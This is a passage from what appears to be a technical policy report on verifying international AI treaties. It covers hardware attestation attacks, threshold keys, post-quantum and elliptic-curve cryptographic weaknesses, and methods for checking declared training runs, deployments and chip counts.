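| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, for the newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys from Intel servers and signing keys from protected software on AMD servers |

All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt their memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an attacker who watches the wires can recognise values without decrypting them. WireTap and TEE.fail watched a processor make a signature, learned the random number k from the pattern of encrypted values, and then calculated the secret key.

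With an extracted key, A could sign false reports about the chip on any computer. B's random number would not help, because A could sign that too. TEE.fail also used forged reports from the main processor to make unprotected work look like confidential computing on an Nvidia chip, without needing to extract a key from the Nvidia chip itself.

Intel and AMD responded that such attacks are outside their threat model (the attacks a product is designed to resist) because they require physical access. Nvidia takes the same position. This is reasonable for cloud customers, since the cloud company guards its buildings and would lose its business if it attacked its customers. But in a treaty, the owner of the building is the suspect, and A could easily afford better equipment than a university laboratory has.

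### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to withstand an owner who attacks the hardware. In one family of designs, called FlexHEG, each AI chip sits beside a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The secure processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with A's declared work, or limit which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

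Nuclear weapons engineers have had to protect codes against thieves with the resources of a state. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that when one control device destroyed itself, chip fragments a millimetre across survived. The engineers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart. The case that accompanies the US president is thick partly to give its alarm time to erase the codes before an explosive jet could disable it. A jet travelling at 8,000 metres a second crosses eight centimetres in 10 microseconds.

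Armed guards also protect nuclear weapons, but A's own guards would protect the 29,000 chips needed for a treaty-sized training run. Chips also fail without tampering. If 1% failed each year, B would have 290 failures to explain and might miss a few unsuccessful attempts to open an enclosure among them. B should therefore collect and examine every failed unit.

Both states would also need to know that the finished chip matched its design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an open problem, along with developing well-tested public designs for attestation and tamper-proofing and getting them into leading chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single method of checking this was good enough against a highly capable attacker, who might alter the chemistry of individual transistors or swap the silicon inside a package.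 Nobody can patch such changes once the chip is in use. The traffic-recording design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids the problem because it doesn't need a chip that both states trust.

Baker and colleagues treat security features in chips as one of six layers of verification. The others are network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. They expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They also warn about mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as check them. A device that can switch off one state's chips would be a tempting weapon for another state, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

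### Who can forge a watermark

Simmons concluded that in any single-key system, a host that can check a message in advance can also forge one. Most watermarks have the same weakness, since anyone with the key to detect the mark can also forge it.

Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, compare digital signatures with shared-key tags for authenticating data that inspectors send from tablets during test-ban inspections. They recommend tags for routine data because tags are faster. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a tag cannot show an outsider who sent the data. For critical evidence they recommend signatures, and they describe a kind that only chosen parties can check. In one version, an inspector can later let everyone check the signature, as protection against blackmail by the inspected state.

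A could also apply the old seismic compromise to watermarks and hand over each key after use. Suppose A commits to a different key for each month and gives B January's key in February. During January, B publishes hashes of any suspicious texts it finds. If one turns out to have the January mark, B could not have used the key to forge it. B would have to wait up to a month to check a text, and texts it had not hashed in time would no longer count as evidence. Someone could also still have forged the text after learning the pattern from enough marked samples.

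### Keys that neither state controls

States A and B should jointly hold some keys, such as the one that certifies B's meters as genuine. In schemes based on discrete logarithms, A can pick a secret number a and publish Gᵃ, while B picks a secret number b and publishes Gᵇ. The product, Gᵃ⁺ᵇ, is the joint public key, and neither state knows the secret key a + b. But if A publishes first, B can publish Gᵇ divided by Gᵃ. The product is then Gᵇ, and B alone has the secret key. To prevent this, both states have to commit to the values they will publish before either reveals its own.

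With a threshold signature, several parties can sign together without assembling the whole key. In the toy RSA scheme with the public key 33 and 3, the secret key 7 can be split so that A holds 3 and B holds 4. To sign the message 4, A computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. B computes 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 25. Multiplying the two remainders gives 775, which leaves 16, the same signature that the whole key would produce.

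In an m-of-n threshold signature scheme, any m of the n parties can sign. Any m parties can therefore forge a signature together, and any n − m + 1 can block one by refusing to take part. If A and B must both sign, either can block a signature. If they add a neutral inspectorate and require any two signatures, neither A nor B can block a signature alone, but the inspectorate can sign with either one without the other's consent.

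*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* (Crawford and Chadwick) describes how an unnamed international body tried to share control of its system. The body monitors the air, the oceans and the ground, much like the organisation behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It considered threshold signatures when it began designing the system in 1999, but the methods of the time had flaws, including one that let a malicious participant learn the whole key during joint generation. Several governments also insisted on the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), because its keys could not be used for encryption, and DSA had no practical threshold version. DSA uses a random number for each signature, which leaves room for a subliminal channel.

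The body relied on people instead. A team at each monitoring station watches the equipment generate its key and sends the public key to the centre in signed messages. Several officers there must agree before the system issues a certificate. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. Staff found public-key cryptography hard to learn. Those who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the extra effort, while the others tended to think it wasn't worth the trouble.

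People who know that others will also check for errors often take less care, so adding checkers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Five independent checkers who each miss one error in ten would all miss the same error only once in 100,000 times. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of six American nuclear weapons that went missing for 36 hours in 2007. Ground crew had loaded them onto an aircraft by mistake, and everyone who should have noticed, from the storage handlers to the navigator, skipped or botched a check.

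### Public logs and disputed revocations

A public log makes it harder to misuse a shared key in secret. Every certificate goes into a list that the operator can extend but cannot change unnoticed, because each new entry changes a published hash. If A issued a certificate for a meter that does not exist, B would see it in the log. Browser makers now require certificates to appear in such logs, a reform that came after the DigiNotar affair. The states would have to compare their copies of the hash, in case the operator showed them different lists. A log would not reveal that someone had stolen a real meter's key and was signing false readings with it, since the meter's certificate would be genuine.

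Once a key is suspect, somebody has to revoke it and make sure that everyone knows. Yilek and colleagues note that an attacker with one of the weak Debian keys could keep impersonating a website after its owner had changed the key, because many programs did not check revocation lists. Similarly, a remote station in the monitoring body's system might obey an operator whose authority the centre had already withdrawn. Replacing a certificate also leaves the system exposed if the new certificate uses the old key. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* describes websites that made this mistake after Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that could expose secret keys.

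Under the industry rules that Netcraft cites, a key is compromised if a practical method of discovering it exists, even without evidence that anyone has used it. By that standard, if a server in A's possession is vulnerable to WireTap or TEE.fail, its Intel attestation keys are already compromised. A and B would have to decide whether to accept such a strict rule before they relied on those chips.

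They would also have to plan for disputes. If one of A's meters records a suspicious burst of power use, A could claim that somebody stole the meter's key and forged the reading. B could make the same claim about a reading that clears A. The treaty could provide that revoking a key does not affect readings already in a shared log unless there is evidence of an earlier theft. It could also treat the site as unmonitored as soon as either side makes such a claim and give inspectors access within three days, so that A could not use a false claim to keep them out. Three days without reliable readings would hide very little of a 100-day training run, but would be long enough to copy finished weights.

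## When a cryptographic assumption or standard loses trust

States A and B can patch software and replace stolen keys, but their treaty may last for decades, and in that time somebody may solve one of the mathematical problems its cryptography relies on. The damage would depend on which security property relied on that problem and how long A and B needed that property to hold.

### How long each property must hold

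B needs soundness only until it has checked a proof. If somebody discovers in 2040 how to forge such proofs, a proof that A submitted in 2027 is still good evidence if nobody could have forged it then. Secrecy has to last much longer, because B can store everything it receives and analyze it with methods discovered later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

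| Property | Whom it protects | How long it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of a proof | B | Until B has checked the proof and logged its date |
| Binding of a commitment | B | Until A's last proof about the contents |
| Hiding and zero knowledge | A | As long as the secret matters |
| Encryption of A's data in transit | A | As long as the secret matters |

After 2040, anyone could forge a proof and claim that it came from 2027, so B should record when each proof arrives by putting its hash into a shared log at that time. A's encryption has to resist attack for as long as its data must stay secret, plus the time A would need to switch algorithms. If its weights must stay secret for 20 years and switching takes five, the encryption it chooses today has to last 25 years.

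### Pedersen and hash-based commitments

The commitment in the example of the four training sites, Gᵃ × Hʳ, is a Pedersen commitment. A small example shows that it is perfectly hiding. Let a and r run from 0 to 4, let G be 3 and H be 4, and calculate modulo 11. If A publishes the commitment 4, the hidden value a could be 0 (with r = 1), 1 (with r = 2), 2 (with r = 3), 3 (with r = 4) or 4 (with r = 0). B cannot work out which, even with unlimited computing power, because all five fit equally well. But A can open the commitment to any of the five if it can work out that H = G⁴. In a real group, only the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem prevents this.

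A hash-based commitment binds A as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. How well it hides A's number depends on the length of the random string that A hashes with the number. If the hash function behaves like a random function, and the string and the hash are both 256 bits long, B could rule out about 37% of the wrong candidates with unlimited computing power, because no string would produce the published hash when combined with them. With a 512-bit string, about 2²⁵⁶ strings would produce the published hash for each candidate, so B would learn practically nothing about the number.

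A treaty's designers should use hardness assumptions mainly for binding and soundness, which A and B can renew, and where possible make secrecy independent of computing power. Pedersen commitments do this well. They also let B add hidden numbers by multiplying commitments, which hashes don't allow. However, a quantum computer could break their binding.

### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly. Such a computer could break many compact proof systems, because they rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute in groups of points on an elliptic curve. No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to threaten keys in use.

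| Part of the system | After a large quantum computer exists |
|---|---|
| Pedersen commitments | A can open them to any value, but old contents stay hidden |
| KZG commitments | Anybody can recover the setup secret s and prove false values |
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including many attestation keys | Anybody can forge them |
| Elliptic-curve key exchange | B can decrypt traffic that it recorded earlier |
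| Sumcheck and lookup arguments | They still work, if the commitments beneath them do |
| SHA-256 | Finding a second file with a given hash takes about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶ |

A plain KZG commitment would also reveal the value of A's polynomial at s, unless A had added a random mask. Apart from that, the main danger to old secrets is the encrypted channel. If A sent its weights to the verification facility over a connection secured by elliptic-curve cryptography, anyone who recorded the traffic would eventually be able to read them, however good the proofs were.

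### The lattice papers

Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted two lattice-based standards in 2024: ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both hide a secret in equations with small errors, such as 3x + 7y ≈ 42 and 5x + 2y ≈ 19, where x is 2 and y is 5. Finding two unknowns is easy, but finding hundreds appears to be infeasible. To save space, the standards use structured lattices, in which one row of coefficients generates many equations. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore this structure.

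On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model. One presents a quantum attack that exploits the structure, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. If the running time were exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, whereas an exponential running time of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

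But the formula leaves out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations, though still far too many to be practical. The standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping n at 256, so their stronger versions do not provide the growth in n that would favour the attack.

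The attack therefore did not break any system in use. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

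### The unpublished findings

A separate set of discoveries may matter more for proofs about AI. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws were mathematical, had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

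Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The inference is based on the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which include most elliptic curves but not RSA or two larger curves, P-384 and P-521. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, the most common NIST curve, was broken. Cryptographers may call a curve "broken" even if the attack is still impractical.

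The NSA's list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which lets B check a KZG proof without knowing s. Valsorda points out that BLS12-381, a popular curve for pairings, has a group of only 255 bits despite its name. zkLLMPoT, the system for proving a model's test score, works in a field of about that size. If Valsorda is right and the attack becomes practical, a state that knew the attack could forge proofs in such systems without waiting for a quantum computer. Pedersen commitments would still keep their contents secret, but B could no longer rely on A's proofs about those contents.

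### Dual_EC_DRBG

B also has to consider whether a rival planted a weakness, as the NSA appears to have done with Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST standardised this random number generator in 2006 with two constants, P and Q, that the NSA supplied. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs Qˢ and replaces s with Pˢ. Anyone who knows a number d such that P = Qᵈ can raise an output to the power d to get the next secret number.

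In a toy version modulo 11, let Q be 2, P be 8 and d be 3. If s is 6, the output is 9, the remainder of 2⁶ = 64, and the next s is 3, the remainder of 8⁶. An eavesdropper who knows d and sees the 9 can compute 9³ = 729, which also leaves a remainder of 3, and then predict everything the generator produces from then on, including encryption keys. The real version used elliptic-curve points and dropped 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper would have had to try about 65,000 possibilities.

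Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose the constants might know d. They could not show that the NSA did, and the standard stayed in force. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against the generator within days and later withdrew it. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in RSA's software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

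The firewall maker Juniper had used the generator with its own Q. In 2015 the company discovered that an intruder had altered its software, and researchers found that the changes included a different Q. The intruder, who had no part in the standard, could then exploit the design to read supposedly private traffic.

### The curve seeds

After this affair, many people also distrusted NIST's elliptic curves. The NSA had supplied numbers, called seeds, that were hashed to produce the curves' coefficients for a standard adopted in 2000. Because of the hashing, the NSA couldn't choose a curve directly, but it could have tried many seeds. If one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, a billion tries would have turned up about one such curve.

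The NSA never explained how it chose the seeds. By one account, an employee generated them by hashing a joke phrase and then forgot the phrase. People tried to recover it by hashing guesses, and Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023. Nobody worked out where the seeds came from until October 2026. The curves had no known weakness, but they were under suspicion for years because there was no record of the seeds' origin.

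The NSA's warning of December 2026 raises the possibility that an elliptic curve's mathematics is weak even if nobody sabotaged the curve. If Valsorda's inference is right, the warning applies equally to P-256 and to Curve25519, which an academic chose by published rules.

To avoid such suspicion, A and B should first agree on a procedure for deriving their constants and only then generate a random number together to feed into it. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. They could instead start from something neither controls, such as the digits of π, but this is less safe if one side writes the procedure, because that side can search for a version that produces constants it can exploit. With 100 famous mathematical constants, ten hash functions and 1,000 ways of encoding the result, it has a million natural-looking candidates to try.

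### Which state knows what

Even if the constants were generated perfectly, B still wouldn't know what A's mathematicians know. Andy Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA has known of the elliptic-curve weakness for more than a decade. The evidence is thin, mainly that the NSA left P-256 off its list of algorithms for top-secret information in 2015. But a rival state can't disprove the suspicion, so it has to plan for the possibility.

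American policy may make this problem worse. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) also reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions. These measures might keep criminals from obtaining attacks, but they would also give every other government reason to assume that the United States can break algorithms it still recommends.

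The suspicion is mutual. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study by Finnish and Chinese universities in which Chinese models helped find 63 flaws in post-quantum technologies, 25 of them critical. China is also choosing its own post-quantum algorithms, and *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers broke five of the candidates on the second day of public review. A treaty between the two countries could hardly rely on a standard that only one of them had written.

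### Two assumptions at once

A and B could require the use of two algorithms, one favoured by each state. For example, A could publish both the SHA-256 hash of a file and its hash under SM3, a Chinese standard. A could then substitute another file only if it matched both hashes. Computing the second hash takes very little work, but SM3 is similar enough to SHA-256 that one discovery might weaken both.

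For encryption, the two sides can run two key exchanges and combine the results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Using ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve exchange adds about two kilobytes to each connection. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which used to oppose such hybrids, now accepts a common one because it is the fastest to deploy.

Proofs are harder to combine. If A proves the same statement in two systems and B requires both proofs to pass, B accepts a false statement only if both systems fail. But A's secrets leak if either system fails to hide them. Publishing two commitments to the same data side by side has the same problem. Using two systems therefore protects B but puts A's secrets at greater risk, unless both systems hide their contents unconditionally. It also takes much more computing. If the second system were as slow as FlashProve, proving 1% of A's traffic in both would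 add about 144% to A's GPU time, instead of 72% with one.

A and B also can't be sure that two assumptions will fail separately. Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, is a common choice for diversifying assumptions. Keyfactor, a security company, reports that in August 2026 four researchers found the first reasonably efficient way to tell its public keys from random noise. This has no immediate effect on the scheme's security, but counting the lattice attack, researchers have now made surprising discoveries about two quite different families within four months.

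### Proofs that need only a hash

Hash-based proof systems avoid elliptic curves and lattices and need no secret setup. Their main drawback is larger proofs, usually tens of kilobytes or more, compared with a few hundred bytes for the most compact elliptic-curve proofs. This is a serious problem on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every proof, but not for a state. B would already have to accept 18.78 MB for each FlashProve proof.

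Signatures can also rely on hashes alone. The smallest signatures in SLH-DSA, NIST's hash-based standard, are nearly 8 kB, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. If each of the 29,000 chips in a treaty-sized training run signed one report a day, B would receive about 230 MB of signatures a day. But signing is slow, which may be awkward for a small sealed meter.

Hash functions also fail, though their record is encouraging. SHA-1 became a standard in 1995. Cryptographers published the first serious attack on it in 2005, but nobody produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash until 2017. With that much warning, the parties to a treaty could replace its hash function in time.

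### Changing algorithms under a treaty

Some failures come with far less than 12 years' notice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a NIST standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that is a drop from 585 years to less than five minutes. The attack was still impractical against the larger versions. Researchers had been able to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers had known of the attack for weeks before the public disclosure, and they withdrew HAWK 17 hours after it, as the newsletter qtonicquantum reports.

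*Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (NIST, 2025) covers crypto agility, the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without interrupting a system. In practice, replacement is slow. Hurst recalls that the US government told its agencies to sign their internet domain names by December 2009, and that scans still find unsigned ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. Hurst also warns that a device gains no protection from trusting a new key while it still trusts the old one. The treaty therefore needs a date after which B rejects the old algorithm, because a cheating A would keep using any accepted algorithm it could break.

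Replacing a signature algorithm is harder in sealed equipment. If a meter cannot change its algorithm, inspectors have to replace the meter, and if it can accept new software, whoever controls the updates might tamper with its readings. A and B could require both states to sign every update, using a hash-based scheme so that updates can still be authenticated if the meter's signature algorithm is broken.

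Agreeing to replace an algorithm may take longer than the technical work of replacing it. A state that secretly knows how to break the current algorithm has a strong incentive to delay. If a state proposes a change, it reveals that it may have found a weakness, and its rival may suspect that the proposed substitute has a back door. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. Technical changes to its annexes can take effect without new ratification if its Executive Council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. In a treaty between two rivals, though, this rule would give each of them a veto.

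A and B would do better to agree on spare algorithms while neither has a reason to stall, and install them from the start. Either state could then order a switch without giving its reasons. B would have to store and test software it might never use, and A might order switches to disrupt monitoring. The treaty could discourage disruptive switches by requiring more recomputation and site visits until the new algorithm is running everywhere.

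## Which AI treaty obligations these tools could check

Suppose states A and B promise to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and therefore to conduct none in secret. They also promise to deploy only models that a joint inspectorate has evaluated, and never to use AI to prepare attacks on each other's power grids. Watermarks are better suited to checking requirements to label AI-generated content than to any of these promises, so B has to rely on proofs, reruns and inspections to verify A's compliance.

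| Promise | Claim that B must check | Best tool | What an accepted result establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy only evaluated models | Replies come from the tested weights | Proofs or reruns of random replies | Nearly all logged replies came from those weights | Whether the test was good, and services outside the log |
| Declare large training runs | The run used the reported compute | Replays of random steps between committed snapshots | Nearly all logged steps are genuine | Hidden training of the starting weights, and distillation |
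| Train nothing large in secret | No other large run took place | Chip counts, power and traffic records, intelligence | The known chips had no room for another run | Chips missing from the count |
| Refrain from a forbidden use | No request served that purpose | Screening of sampled requests in a joint facility | The sampled requests looked innocent to the agreed test | The user's purpose, and small separate machines |

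### Deploying only evaluated models

Cryptography fits this promise best, because B can point to a specific weights file and a specific log of replies. If A has committed to both in advance and at least 1% of the replies came from another model, checking 300 random replies would probably reveal the substitution.

A rule on which patches need a full evaluation may be harder to write than to check. Suppose A releases a patch every week, and a full evaluation takes four weeks. If every patch needed one, A's users would wait four weeks even for urgent security repairs. The treaty could let a patch go live after a quick automatic test if it used at most 1% of the computation that trained the model. But 52 such patches could add up to 52% in a year, so the limit should apply to the total for all changes since the last full evaluation. B could check that total by having randomly chosen steps of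 the patches replayed.

Some models are never released to the public. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, which builds verification tools, gives the example of a model that a company uses only for its own AI research. B can't access such a model through a customer account, so it would need devices on the data centre's cables to confirm that A's log was complete.

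### Declaring large training runs

A full cryptographic proof of a run at the threshold would take millions of chips, so B's best option is to have randomly chosen steps replayed. If the replays match, B can add up the operations in the log and have some confidence in the total.

The total depends on what counts as one run. Suppose A uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model on text, 2 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems and 2 × 10²⁵ to train the model on those problems. Each stage is below the threshold, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The treaty should therefore count every operation that contributed to the finished weights, including those that produced training data.

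B also needs the evidence in time to act on it. Daley points out that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no warning, though it still provides information. A's 29,000 chips perform about 10²⁴ operations a day. If A commits to a snapshot every week and the inspectorate checks it within another week, B's figure is never more than two weeks old, and in two weeks the chips can perform about 14% of the threshold number of operations.

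Even an accurate count will gradually become less informative. Daley notes that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or abilities could hold indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. In their view, states could instead use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so they can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

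### Training nothing in secret

Proofs and reruns cover only the work that A has declared, on machines that B knows about. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, states more generally that self-reporting does not replace external verification. Baker and colleagues divide the remaining problem into showing that known data centres did no undeclared work and showing that there are no hidden data centres.

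For known data centres, B can compare the amount of computation the chips could have performed with the amount A has accounted for. Suppose A declares 100,000 chips. Running all year at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations. If A's verified logs cover 92% of that, the other 8%, about 10²⁶ operations, is just enough for a secret run at the threshold. With a million chips, 0.8% would be enough, so B's percentage margin of error has to shrink as A's fleet grows.

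A may say that the missing 8% was idle time. B can test this with power meters. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. But they expect such measurements to be imprecise and recommend them mainly where a small undeclared fraction would be tolerable. B would need a more precise method for a fleet of a million chips.

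Limiting the connections between chips could help keep those meant only for serving finished models from being used to train new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping the chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each set and a very slow link to the outside. A slow link of one megabyte a second would be ample for text questions and answers. But to train a model together, the sets would have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one update is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send at that speed. A set of 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Training methods that exchange updates less often or compress them would weaken this limit.

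Hidden data centres are harder to deal with. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so the 29,000 chips for a threshold run would need about 38 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that, so A could power a secret site without using the public grid. Satellite images may not distinguish an AI data centre from other industrial buildings. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from those factories.

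Counting chips in declared buildings cannot reveal chips kept elsewhere. Inspectors should instead pick serial numbers at random from the factories' production records and ask A to show them those chips. Suppose the factories made two million chips for A, and A has hidden 40,000, more than enough for a threshold run. If the inspectors ask for 300 chips, they have a 99.8% chance of picking at least one that A has hidden. A could claim that the missing chip had broken, so the treaty should require A to keep broken chips for inspection.

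This method requires complete production records and works poorly for chips sold before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the world had a few million high-performance AI chips, and they knew of no central record of their locations.

Spies and whistleblowers have to find violations that the count misses. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. People working on a secret training run could also expose it. The papers that introduced GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing the project, B would have a 95% chance of hearing about it. With 30 people, the chance would be only 26%, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams.

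A cheating state will look for the weakest point in verification. If B would detect a false log 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, A will build the hidden data centre. Better proofs would then not improve B's chances of catching A.

### Refraining from a forbidden use

A promise not to prepare attacks on a power grid concerns the purpose of a computation, which is not a property of the computation itself. An engineer who wants to repair a power station's control software and one who wants to attack it can both ask a model to find flaws in the software, and the chips will perform the same multiplications and produce the same answer. Biotechnology poses a similar problem because, as Daley notes, a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

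B could try to judge the requests themselves. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a platform meant to show that chips ran only approved models and were not used for any purpose on a banned list. It combines cable taps with checks of a random sample in an isolated facility, and its records would link each pass through a model to a specific chip and time.

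Suppose the facility screens a million requests a day, one of which is forbidden, and its test wrongly flags 0.1% of the permitted ones. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most one correct one. Somebody would have to read the flagged requests to tell them apart, and many would come from A's engineers looking for weaknesses in A's own grid. A would be reluctant to let B's officials see those. A could also split an attack into steps that each look harmless.

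Counting chips would not help much either, because the forbidden use might need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues designed their plan for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and they concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability. This objection is convincing against bans on particular uses but weaker against limits on training. NIPP itself describes the rivalry as a competition over inputs such as compute, chip factories and energy, and inspectors can count chips and watch factories, even if arms control was not designed for that.

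A and B could replace the ban on a purpose with a narrower rule about something B can observe. For example, they could agree that certain data centres will run only listed models, or that no declared model will train on technical data about the other side's grid. B could check these rules with reruns, but A could obey both rules and still prepare an attack.

### Plans for a whole regime

Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The more detailed plans differ mainly in what they would rely on while the technology matures.

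| Plan | Main elements | Readiness, by its authors' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors, a chip registry and cameras first, secure hardware later | Inspections at once, a registry within a year, the general FlexHEG design in two to five years |
| Harack and colleagues | Commitments checked in a neutral data centre | Devices outside the chips perhaps within months, rules on data centres verifiable after five years of serious effort |
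| Baker and colleagues | Six largely independent layers | Whistleblower programmes and interviews first, technical layers after substantial research |
| Shih and colleagues | Oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification together | Maturity varies by mechanism |

Scher and Thiergart argue mainly that access can often substitute for technology. If nobody has built a chip that reliably reports its own location, an inspector can go and look at it. Their time estimates assume political will comparable to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the estimates. They made them in November 2024, but that political will has not appeared, so the passing of two years is little evidence of whether the estimates were accurate.

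Harack and colleagues would automate more of the checking. Their neutral data centre resembles the joint facility for reruns, and programs there would check A's data against its earlier commitments. The states would choose whether people should step in when the automated results are ambiguous. For armed forces, they propose research into data centres in shipping containers that could be moved to undisclosed locations while still being monitored.

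Baker and colleagues want enough redundancy that each layer could detect a breach on its own. The layers based on people could start soonest, but their reliability is uncertain because a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely.

Shih and colleagues distinguish three approaches that are meant to complement each other. Natural examples would be inspectors in a data centre, a proof of inference and a tap on the building's cables. The paper has authors from both China and the West, which is some evidence that experts on the two sides can at least agree on a common vocabulary. Shih and colleagues still see a need for more research, testing and talks with governments and industry.

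The *System overview* tentatively favors reruns in an isolated facility, with a switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they mature enough to become the better option. This order makes sense for training, where proofs are still far too slow. For inference, proofs of a small sample are already practical. Amodo notes that some tools can check only a single claim, so governments will have to specify which claims matter most.

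### Better assurance can expose more secrets

An essay in Lawfare makes the optimistic case that the United States and China could use these tools to check each other without giving up their secrets.

Daley replies that the results themselves can reveal information. Suppose A proves every week how many operations its data centres performed. Each proof is zero-knowledge, but after a year B has 52 totals. A sudden drop may reveal a power failure, and a regular rhythm may reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments. B can combine the totals with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, and analyse everything again when it has better AI.

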